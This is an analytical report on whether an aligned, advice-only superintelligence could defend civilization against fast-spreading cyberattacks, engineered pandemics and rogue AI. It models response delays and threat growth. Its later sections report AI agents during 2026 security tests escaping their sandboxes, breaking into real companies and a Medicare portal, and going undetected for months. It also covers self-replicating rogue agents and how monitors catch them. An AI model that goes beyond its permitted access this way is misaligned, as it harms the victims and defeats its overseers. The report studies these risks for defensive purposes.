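# Could a superintelligence that only gives advice protect civilization from fast-moving threats?

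## What an advice-only superintelligence is and what it would have to defend against

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field. People who study the risks of building one have long considered a restricted version, called an oracle, that only answers questions. Humans read its answers and decide whether to act on them.

Most of the literature on oracles deals with the danger from the oracle itself, which might lie or talk its keepers into releasing it. This report assumes that the oracle is aligned, meaning that its aims don't conflict with those of the people it serves, and that it answers honestly and far better than any human expert could. Its users may still doubt all this, and their doubts take time to settle. The question is whether answers are enough when a danger comes from somewhere else and grows within seconds,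 days or weeks.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted superintelligent systems into four types in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad objectives without asking each time. A tool is software with no goals of its own. The types overlap, since an oracle could be a tool, like a vastly better pocket calculator, or an agent with goals whose builders have restricted it to answering questions.

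When a power grid is failing, an oracle explains how to reroute the current. A genie reroutes it on command and then stops. A sovereign has a standing instruction to keep the power on, so it starts rerouting before anyone asks.

Before the book appeared, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to fulfil their owners' wishes, and with "sovereign AI", which follows its own goals. It also gives a reason to expect a safe oracle to be easier to build than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would each want an acting AI to hold different values, but they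 would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The oracle's builders therefore don't have to settle which values it should hold. That disagreement would return in an emergency, because the oracle leaves people to decide, for example, whether to close the ports.

According to *Superintelligence 15*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, he held that the types do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve, since each could more or less emulate the others. For instance, an oracle can supply the design for a genie, and a genie's owner can order it to do nothing but answer questions. But the types may still differ in how long they take. The same notes list slowness among the costs of human oversight. A machine that checks in with its overseers once a day loses little time, while one whose overseers must understand every internal decision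 could become very slow. An oracle can think without such supervision, but a person has to be involved in every outward step that follows.

### One emergency and three grades of oracle

"Advice-only" systems can offer different amounts of help, and the differences matter a good deal when time is short. Suppose a country has an oracle, and at two in the morning malicious code starts to spread among the computers that control its power grid.

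A strict oracle answers only when somebody asks. It says nothing until six, when an engineer who has seen several substations restart asks it why. It answers immediately and correctly, but by then the code has been active for four hours. If she had asked how to restart a substation faster, the oracle would have answered that question well without mentioning the code.

An alerting oracle also volunteers warnings. At four minutes past two, it puts a message on the duty officer's screen saying what the code is, where it will go next, and how long the rest of the grid has. It can do this and still only answer questions if the operators leave one question standing ("is there anything we should know?") and the machine answers it every few seconds. This requires a live view of the grid, which some designers would refuse to give. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* predicts that an oracle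 would probably have no internet connection.

A drafting oracle sends the same warning and also prepares the response. The officer receives a program that removes the code, an ordered list of connections to cut, and ready-to-sign messages to the neighbouring grids. People still have to read all this, believe it, approve it and act on it.

That last machine is very close to a genie. Bostrom described genies with a preview function, which explain what they are about to do before they do it. A drafting oracle with a "run" button that executes its drafts would be one of these. Steve drew the same line when a reader asked about voice assistants, saying that one that can call the emergency services on request, as well as report the weather, is already an agent.

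The strict grade saves the hours or years that experts would have spent finding the answer. Alerting saves the time that would pass before anyone noticed a threat, and drafting saves the time it takes to turn an answer into something usable. No grade shortens the time people need to approve and carry out the work.

### What earlier proposals expected of a system that does not act

The best-known early argument for such a system came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on giving AI agents safe goals, for neglecting this alternative. His example in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

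Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing in one step. Both first calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given their existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool gives its user a summary of the action, its likely intermediate effects and the other options that scored well.

Karnofsky expected this design to protect people from the machine itself. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nothing in its two steps gives it a reason to trick anyone, and its users could inspect its reasoning and run experiments safely. They could even ask it how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky admitted he was not highly confident that thinking and acting separate so cleanly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, had earlier objected to oracles in general because he thought a machine needs goals even to decide how to think.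 We can set that dispute aside here because we are assuming the oracle acts in good faith.

Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, which matters in emergencies. If it would do better with more data, it reports what to collect and why, and people go and collect it. This hardly matters when planning a route or designing a bridge, but it is awkward in an outbreak, where yesterday's data are already out of date. Karnofsky did allow that operators could drop particular human checks on data collection, field by field, once experience had shown that the tool's proposals were sound. They would need to do this in the years before an outbreak.

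Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has since turned a related idea into a research programme, much of it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns a probability of 0.05.

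*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits agency into three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and affordances (the actions open to the system). The design based on this analysis would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. An oracle's only affordance is giving answers, which affect the world only through the people who read them.

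The 2025 paper lists three uses for such a system. Scientists could use it to speed up research, in medicine for example. Developers could use it to investigate whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. This last use seems closest to defence, but it only covers AI systems that somebody has placed behind the guardrail. It would not check the actions of a criminal's malicious program or of an AI that has escaped its operators.

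Bengio and colleagues wrote that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", since laws and treaties can make such a system less likely but cannot rule it out. This concession deserves some weight because they would prefer that nobody needed agents. But they wrote only "may", in a passage about why anyone would want to build a superintelligence, and they did not estimate how fast a rogue system would spread or how fast people with good advice could respond.

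The group's newer work strengthens the case for honesty but does not close this gap. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the Predictor, the component that outputs probabilities. The Predictor's training never uses the real-world effects of its answers as feedback, so it does not reward answers that steer events. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Intuitively, a Predictor could do serious harm only by understating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the possible Predictors, and nothing in the training favors them.

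The proof covers hidden aims, but not misuse by humans or honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. For defence, the exclusion of honest mistakes matters more, because nobody has much data on the first day of an attack with a new pathogen.

In its basic form, the Scientist AI is also a strict oracle. It handles each query with no memory of earlier ones, so it does not monitor anything by itself. Ordinary software around it, which the researchers call a scaffold, would have to supply the questions and act on the answers. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor supervises by forecasting the likely consequences but does not deploy the patch itself.

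Bengio now seems more willing to go beyond advice. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that building honesty into AI would make it safe. The host, Rob Wiblin, reports that Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, an advice-only system is a step toward a safe agent, and the question becomes how well civilization could defend itself before that agent exists.

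### What makes a threat fast-moving

A threat is fast-moving if its containment window is shorter than human institutions' usual response latency, or so little longer that an ordinary delay would use up the difference. The containment window runs from the first detectable sign of the threat to the point after which nobody can stop it without unacceptable harm or expense. Response latency runs from the same first sign to the moment countermeasures take effect.

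This makes speed relative to the defender. An outbreak that a country with good laboratories contains in time may be fast-moving for a neighbour without them. Speed is also separate from severity. An asteroid due to strike in thirty years could be worse than any epidemic without being fast-moving, because governments could consult an oracle about it for a decade, argue over the advice, and still have time to build what it recommended.

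The relevant threats grow by copying themselves. Each infected person or machine infects others, so the total doubles at fairly regular intervals until few targets remain or somebody intervenes. A delay therefore multiplies the remaining work. Three cases fit this definition, and they grow on quite different timescales.

*Cyberattacks.* A self-spreading program enters a computer through a flaw, uses that computer to find and enter others, and can spread worldwide in minutes or hours. Defenders have to identify the flaw, write a fix and get it installed on machines that belong to many thousands of separate owners.

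In an *engineered pandemic*, someone alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, kills more often or evades existing vaccines, and cases double over days after its release. Defenders need physical supplies, such as tests, masks, drugs and vaccines, which factories have to make and people have to accept.

A *rogue AI*, meaning one outside any operator's control, copies itself onto rented or stolen computers and uses them to earn money, break into more machines and make more copies. Defenders have to find and shut down those copies across many companies and countries while the system adapts to what they do.

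### Whether knowledge or execution is the scarce input

One argument that an oracle could protect civilization is that defenders usually lose time because they don't know which flaw the attacker used, which drug will work, or where the copies are running. Experts take anywhere from days to years to find out, and an oracle would cut that to minutes. Civilization already has the network engineers, factories, hospitals and armies it needs, but wastes much of their effort on wrong guesses. People could also ask for secure software and better vaccines years before an attack. Steve made a version of this argument, suggesting that oracles could automate the development of new technology and greatly improve human decisions, and asking why we should build anything more. He offered it with low confidence, and in 2022 he added that it no longer reflected his thinking. The argument still stands despite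 his change of mind, because it depends on how much of a defender's delay comes from ignorance, and that varies by threat.

The opposing answer is that even a perfect plan stops nothing until somebody carries it out. Suppose the right advice arrives in the first minute, but people need a day to believe it, authorize it and put it into effect. A threat that doubles every hour would by then have grown more than sixteen-million-fold, unless it had run out of targets. Better advice would reduce that growth only if it also shortened the delay. Attackers who let their machines act avoid this delay. A commenter on Steve's post pointed to high-frequency trading, where taking the human out of the loop is an advantage because it allows faster reactions. Similarly, a car passenger with a flawless adviser still cannot brake in time for a child who runs into the road. On this view, governments would be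 in the same position during the worst cyberattacks, and perhaps when facing a rogue AI.

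## The race between a threat's growth and the human response

Either side of that argument could be right, depending on the threat, how long each part of a response takes, and how far the threat multiplies in the meantime. Simple arithmetic can describe both the delays and the growth.

### Seven steps from the first sign to the countermeasure

Response latency consists of seven steps. The table shows them for an invented case in which malware is spreading through hospital computers and human experts do all the thinking. The durations are illustrative and total ten days.

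| Step | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Somebody notices that something is wrong | 2 |
| Ask | Somebody puts the right question to the experts | 0.5 |
| Answer | The experts work out what is happening and what would stop it | 3 |
| Check | The people who will rely on the answer satisfy themselves that it is right | 1 |
| Decide | Somebody with authority approves the plan | 1 |
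| Coordinate | The hospitals and their suppliers agree who does what | 1 |
| Implement | Crews clean the machines and close the flaw | 1.5 |

Real responses are messier. Some steps overlap, and a crew whose fix fails has to go back and ask again.

Public health agencies time parts of this sequence against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the authorities, and seven more to complete early actions such as sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were six days for detection, less than a day for notification, and eight days for the early actions. Only 11 of the 41 emergencies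 met the whole target. The full delay is longer than these times suggest, because a response still needs time to work after the early actions are complete.

Officials in the five countries also listed what had slowed them down, which bears on the dispute about knowledge and execution. Of 41 obstacles to detection, 12 involved health workers who didn't know or didn't suspect the disease, a problem an alerting oracle could help with. But of the 56 obstacles to the response, nine concerned the resources to get started, seven were shortages of medical countermeasures or protective equipment, seven were delays in laboratory confirmation, and only one was an inadequate risk assessment or preparedness plan.

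This suggests that better advice would have sped up detection more than response. But most of these outbreaks involved familiar diseases such as measles, cholera and Lassa fever, which doctors already knew how to handle. Doctors would have much more to work out with a pathogen nobody had seen before.

Human institutions can be much faster than this. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, studied 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. The median time was under a day each for detection and notification and two days for the early actions, and half the events met the full 7-1-7 target. Thai law requires officials to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate within twelve, and 99% of events involving those diseases met the seven-day response target. The two studies cover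 different mixes of events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better Thailand is, but it does show that latency depends on how a country organises itself. Patients who put off seeing a doctor and weak coordination between agencies still caused delays in Thailand, and an oracle would have limited influence over either.

### How long defenders have

Security engineers have a rule for comparing a defender's speed with an attacker's. Winn Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, where P is the time a protective barrier holds, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. In his example of a jewellery shop, detection and reaction together take 121 seconds, nearly all of which is the time a police car takes to arrive. The police will arrive before the robbers break in only if the window resists a hammer for longer than that.

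A threat that copies itself has no single pane of glass to break. Defenders get their time from the number of doublings that remain before it is too big to stop. Suppose that N₀ machines are infected at the first detectable sign, that the number doubles every T, and that defenders can no longer contain it once it reaches K. After a time t there are N₀ × 2^(t/T) infected machines. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the containment window:

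**containment window = T × log₂(K/N₀)**

The logarithm simply counts doublings. Going from one infected machine to a million takes 19.9 of them.

| Doubling time | Window if the first sign comes at 1 infection | Window if the first sign comes at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 day | 20 days | 10 days |
| 3 days | 60 days | 30 days |

The 8.5-second doubling time is roughly that of the 2003 computer worm Slammer in its early spread, and the other two are round numbers for comparison. The ten-day hospital response would fit easily within a 60-day window. It would take up half of a 20-day window, or all the time left if the first sign came only at the thousandth infection. With an 8.5-second doubling time, the window would close before anyone finished reading the first alert.

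Because the formula contains a logarithm, extra capacity adds little time. If defenders could contain a threat ten times as large, they would gain 3.3 doublings, which is about three days for a threat that doubles daily and 28 seconds for one like Slammer. To double the 20-day window through capacity alone, they would have to be able to contain a trillion infections, but slowing the spread so that the threat doubles every two days would have the same effect. An oracle that finds a way to slow a threat is therefore more useful than one that finds a way to contain a larger one.

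### Removing copies faster than they appear

Defenders who start in time can still lose. While the threat keeps copying itself, they have to eliminate copies faster than new ones appear. A doubling time of T corresponds to a continuous growth rate of g = ln 2/T, or about 0.69/T. If defenders remove a share r of the copies per unit of time, the total changes at the rate

**dN/dt = (g − r) × N**

and it shrinks only if r is greater than ln 2/T. In plain terms, the clean-up working alone would have to halve the number of copies in less time than the threat working alone would double it. For a one-day doubling time, the removal rate must exceed 0.69 per day. At 0.6 the total still grows, though it now doubles about once a week, and this at least gives people longer to find something better. At 1.0 the total falls, but bringing a thousand infections down to one takes more than three weeks.

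*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. In its simplest model, each agent makes one attempt per time interval. A successful attempt adds κ new agents on average, and a fraction μ of existing agents disappears each interval because somebody shuts them down or they lose their computing resources. The population grows only if the chance of success is greater than μ/κ. For example, if a success adds half an agent on average and a tenth of the agents disappear each interval, the agents need to succeed more than 20% of the time.

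Their main result is that if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often, a small population may die out while a large one takes off, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Defenders would then need a higher removal rate the longer they waited, and the window formula, which assumes a constant doubling time, would overestimate how much time they had. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model, not a forecast. It ignores possible shortages of computers to break into, and it assumes that an agent's risk of removal doesn't depend on how many others there are. Both assumptions favour the agents, since a large population might, for example, be easier to spot.

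Human clean-up crews face a related problem even if the threat never gets better at spreading. A crew can clean only a fixed number of machines per day, so the share it removes each day falls as the infection grows. With a capacity of C machines per day, the crew keeps up only while the number of infected machines is below C/g. This limit is one explanation for K. Suppose the hospitals' crews can clean 500 machines a day and the program doubles daily from a single machine. The point of no return is then about 720 machines, which the program reaches after nine and a half days.

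The table's K of one million therefore assumes that crews can clean nearly 700,000 machines a day against a threat that doubles daily, and about 82,000 per second against one that doubles every 8.5 seconds. No human workforce could reach the faster rate, however early it started.

### What an instant answer saves

In the hospital example, the experts' thinking takes three of the ten days. An oracle that replaced only this step could cut the response to seven days at best, by answering instantly and perfectly. That would make the response 1.43 times as fast.

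Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. In a paper on machines with many processors, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, and that this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. This overhead alone would then limit the gain to a factor of five to seven, no matter how many processors shared the rest. Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is short. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

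**1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

With f = 0.3 and s infinite, the formula gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. An adviser twenty times as fast as the human experts would give 1.40, because it would finish their three days of work in under four hours. So most of the time saved in this example doesn't require a superintelligence. A superintelligence adds a better answer, but the formula doesn't measure the quality of answers.

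Recent papers on AI-assisted work use the same arithmetic. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing the design takes a fifth of the time, a tool that writes twenty times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the part that is hard to speed up is human thinking about whatever is new in a task, so adding more AI agents doesn't help. An oracle would do much of that thinking, but people would still have to check its advice and decide what to do.

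Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change the length of the others, but neither has to be true here. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that overlapping tasks can finish sooner even if the total work stays the same. If the hospitals began their day of coordination while the experts were still thinking, the human response would take nine days, and the oracle's instant answer would save only two. The oracle could also lengthen a step, since people who would have trusted their own experts after a day of checking might want two days to check a machine's answer.

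An alerting oracle with a live view of the hospital network could also save nearly all of the two and a half days spent detecting and asking. That leaves four and a half days, a 2.2-fold speed-up. A drafting oracle might shorten the last two steps, but checking and deciding would still take two days in this example.

Cutting the response from ten days to seven is a speed-up of only 1.43, but Amdahl's law doesn't account for the threat's growth, and each day matters more when the threat is doubling. After ten days, the crews that can clean 500 machines a day face about 1,000 infected machines, which produce some 700 new infections a day, so the crews fall further behind. After seven days, they face 128 and can clean them all in about seven hours. Saving three days decides the outcome here, but it would only be a convenience against a threat with a 60-day window and would make no difference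 against Slammer. An oracle's speed therefore helps most when the human response is only slightly too slow.

### Evidence from software development

Software development is something like a natural experiment in faster drafting, because AI tools now write much of the code while people still review it and decide when to release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with developers who were privately using AI.

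Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program) and produced about 17 times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, so most of the extra code did not reach users.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with fresh effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 0.25. A value below 1 means that more of one input cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other, so extra code is of little use without people to review it. The gain at the next stage is therefore limited even if the earlier stage becomes infinitely productive. If a 1% increase in code would normally raise the next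 stage's output by 0.5%, unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, as long as the human effort there stays fixed.

A drafting oracle would be in a similar position. The headline comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair, though. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because those tools cannot release software directly. Without those tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

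There are bigger reasons to be cautious about applying the result to emergencies. The study counts how much developers produced, not how long changes took to reach users. Its measures of quality are indirect, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. None of the developers were responding to an emergency such as a spreading worm. A developer with twice as much code may see no reason to publish twice as many programs, whereas a hospital under attack would pull people off other work to review a fix. Demirer and colleagues also expect that better AI could write code that needs less review. Their findings are decent evidence that the stages done by people can cancel out most of a large gain in drafting, but weak evidence of how much they would cancel out in a crisis.

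### Where the model breaks down

Exponential growth stops when targets run out. A worm that can infect only 100,000 machines will never reach a million, so the three-minute window in the table does not apply to it. Defenders would still have little time, because at 8.5 seconds per doubling the worm would infect all 100,000 in about two and a half minutes. The formula also assumes that early growth is smooth, but a single infected person may recover without infecting anybody, so the calculation describes only the outbreaks that start to spread.

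Some attacks don't grow. If someone has secretly planted malicious code in a thousand substations and set it to run at noon, the number of infected machines stays the same when the attack begins. The window for response is the time between the first sign of the code and noon. If the first sign is the blackout, the window is zero. Schwartau's inequality still covers this case, but the doubling formula doesn't, because there is no doubling time and no removal rate to beat.

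The oracle could also find a better plan, which could be worth far more than getting a plan sooner. Suppose the crews' best method removes infections at a rate of 0.6 per day and the program doubles daily. The crews will lose however soon they begin, provided the program doesn't run out of machines. If the oracle finds a single command that makes the program delete itself wherever it is running, the removal rate might jump to 5 per day, and the crews could win even if the oracle took as long to answer as the human experts. The plan would still have to arrive while the threat was small enough to contain, but a higher removal rate would let the crews contain a larger threat.

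Finally, the ten days begin at the first sign of the threat, so acting on advice before then uses none of them. Suppose the hospitals had asked the oracle a year earlier how such a program might get in, and had fixed two-thirds of their vulnerable machines. A program that picks its targets at random would then find a third as many openings and would double every three days instead of every day. If the response still took ten days, about ten machines would be infected by then instead of a thousand.

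## Noticing the threat and asking the right question in time

An oracle can't answer a question that nobody has asked, or read a log that nobody has given it. Noticing the problem and asking about it took two and a half of the ten days in the hospital example, and months in several real incidents in 2026.

### The wait before anyone asks

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic started searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents. The models were asked to break into fictional companies and told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding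 between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left them with access. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but the earliest dated from April.

Anthropic already had the records it needed to find the breaches, but about three months passed before anyone looked. The search then took a day. A strict oracle could have cut that day to minutes, but it would not have shortened the three months, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to ask about. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches either, so they would have had no reason to consult an oracle of their own.

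If Anthropic had asked even just once a week whether any model had reached a system it shouldn't have, and handed over that week's logs, it would have cut the wait to a week at most. But somebody has to think of the question, and Anthropic thought of it only after reading about OpenAI.

Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular notified the laboratories involved, and that Google publicly confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce anything because its safety checks had worked as intended.

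The dates suggest that one disclosure prompted the rest. OpenAI published on 21 July, Anthropic began looking on 23 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular had alerted the other laboratories by the end of the month. Google's silence probably did little harm, since its competitors had already given everyone reason to check. If Google had been the first to find such a breach and had kept quiet, the others might still not have checked for one.

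### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows what took up the time at each stage. Early on 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent used the public reporting page to run commands on the server and read some internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

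| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI or the agency notices | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI investigates before telling the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI's email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister admitted staff checked this mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The prime minister's office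 heard about the breach on 19 September, four days after the portal had gone offline.

A strict oracle at OpenAI could have shortened the 29 days of investigation, but not the 54 days before it. An alerting oracle with a live view of the agents' logs could have raised the alarm on the first morning and established most of the facts at the same time. That would have removed up to 83 of the 88.5 days. People spent the other five and a half days opening the email, confirming the flaw and agreeing to take the portal offline. A threat that doubles daily would grow about 45-fold in that time.

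Those last days are a poor guide to how fast people would act in an emergency, because the breach did not spread, the agency rated its impact as low, and nobody had much reason to work through the weekend. The 54 days are a better guide, because people can't rush to respond to something they don't know has happened.

Other cases suggest long delays are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. This includes time companies spent investigating and deciding what to publish, so it overstates how long they took to notice, but the ledger also leaves out incidents nobody has noticed yet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses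 four more rogue AI incidents*, adds two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later.

Destructive attacks are easier to notice, but people may still notice them too late. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* relays an unverified account by David Kennedy, a security specialist who was helping an unnamed company. He said that AI agents got in, stole data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes, and that staff realised about four and a half hours later, when their systems began to fail. If he is right, the attack was over hours before anyone knew to ask an oracle about it.

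### What an alerting oracle needs

An alerting oracle can warn only about threats that show up in the data it receives. Evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's logs, and perhaps also in the agency's. A government oracle without access to either could not have detected the breach, however intelligent it was.

The warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The officer on duty should be able to take a portal offline or wake the person who can. A recipient without that authority can only forward the message and wait, though one who has it may still ignore the warning. OpenAI's email was accurate and offered a briefing, but it sat for a day and a half in a mailbox that people associated with hoaxes.

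False alarms lead people to neglect warnings. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had breached real organisations. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would have raised 141 false alarms, more than twenty for every real one. Staff would soon stop hurrying to check them. If the monitor had wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would have raised one or two false alarms, and people could have investigated every alarm the same day. A superintelligence's better judgement would therefore help a great deal. It could also attach a probability to each warning, but people would still have to decide beforehand how high that probability must be before they act.

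### What continuous monitoring saves and what it costs

Supporters of an alerting oracle can reply that these delays show only what happens when nobody is watching. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) exceeded their permitted limits in 10 of 122 runs. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute detected the problem on 28 July from unusual data transfers and contained it in about an hour. So the behaviour lasted about three days, compared with months at Anthropic and OpenAI.

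The AI search company Perplexity was also fairly quick to notice an AI agent trying to break into its systems that autumn. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the attacker created its first accounts between 24 and 28 October, and Perplexity's own AI agent platform flagged the activity on 2 November, five to nine days later. The attacker spread its probing over so many accounts that none of them showed the whole pattern. An oracle that could see all the accounts at once should notice such an attack sooner.

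Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and organisations are more willing to publicise attacks they detected than ones they missed. But Anthropic also concluded that real-time monitoring of its logs would have helped reveal its problem sooner. The reply seems right about most of the delay in noticing, at least on systems whose owners agree to monitoring. Criminals won't share their logs with an oracle, so the oracle would have to monitor the networks and hospitals where their attacks might show up.

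Monitoring for these threats puts people's privacy at risk. An oracle needs current medical records to detect a new disease, and it may need people's conversations with AI systems to detect rogue AI. An oracle that answers every question truthfully doesn't protect the people in those records, because a government can ask it which patients attended a protest as well as which ones have an unexplained fever.

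The data could also leak. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test in which the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and login credentials. Outsiders later opened the addresses and used the credentials. An oracle's operators might be far more careful than those services, but they would hold much more valuable data.

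Designers can reduce some of these drawbacks. A one-way connection would let the oracle receive data while keeping messages to people as its only output. This would partly answer the objection to connecting it. The AISI case also suggests that monitoring the flow of data, without reading its contents, can catch some threats. Neither measure would stop an attacker who controls a hospital's computers from sending the oracle false but reassuring readings.

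### Finding out who is responsible

People who notice an attack may still not know which question matters most. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored this in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of about two hours, each with 11 to 14 participants. The participants, who included current and former government officials, RAND analysts and other researchers, played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis.

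The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

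Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to cooperate quickly in locking down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so participants put a high value on attribution, or establishing who is behind an attack. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

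Everyone wanted to know who the culprit was, unsurprisingly, since the script withheld it. The script also fixed the delay at a week, so the exercise is not evidence of how long attribution would really take. It is more informative that the responses were incompatible, because a wrong guess could have set the government against a country whose help it needed. Attribution alone was not enough, either. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might give participants rapid attribution, which would come closer to testing what an oracle could add.

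Given the malicious code and some logs, an oracle could probably work out how the attack spreads, which flaw it uses and what would block it. Blame is harder, because the same evidence may fit several culprits. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two suspects:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one suspect carried out the attack than if another did. Suppose China, a terrorist group and a rogue AI are equally likely suspects at first. If the attack used a program that anyone can download, and each of the three would have left the same traces, the ratios are all 1 and a perfect reasoner still gives each suspect a probability of one third. If investigators then seize a server whose contents are fifty times as probable if a rogue AI was responsible as if either of the others was, the probability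 of a rogue AI rises to 50/52, or 96%. The oracle could do this calculation instantly, but it would need people to obtain the server first.

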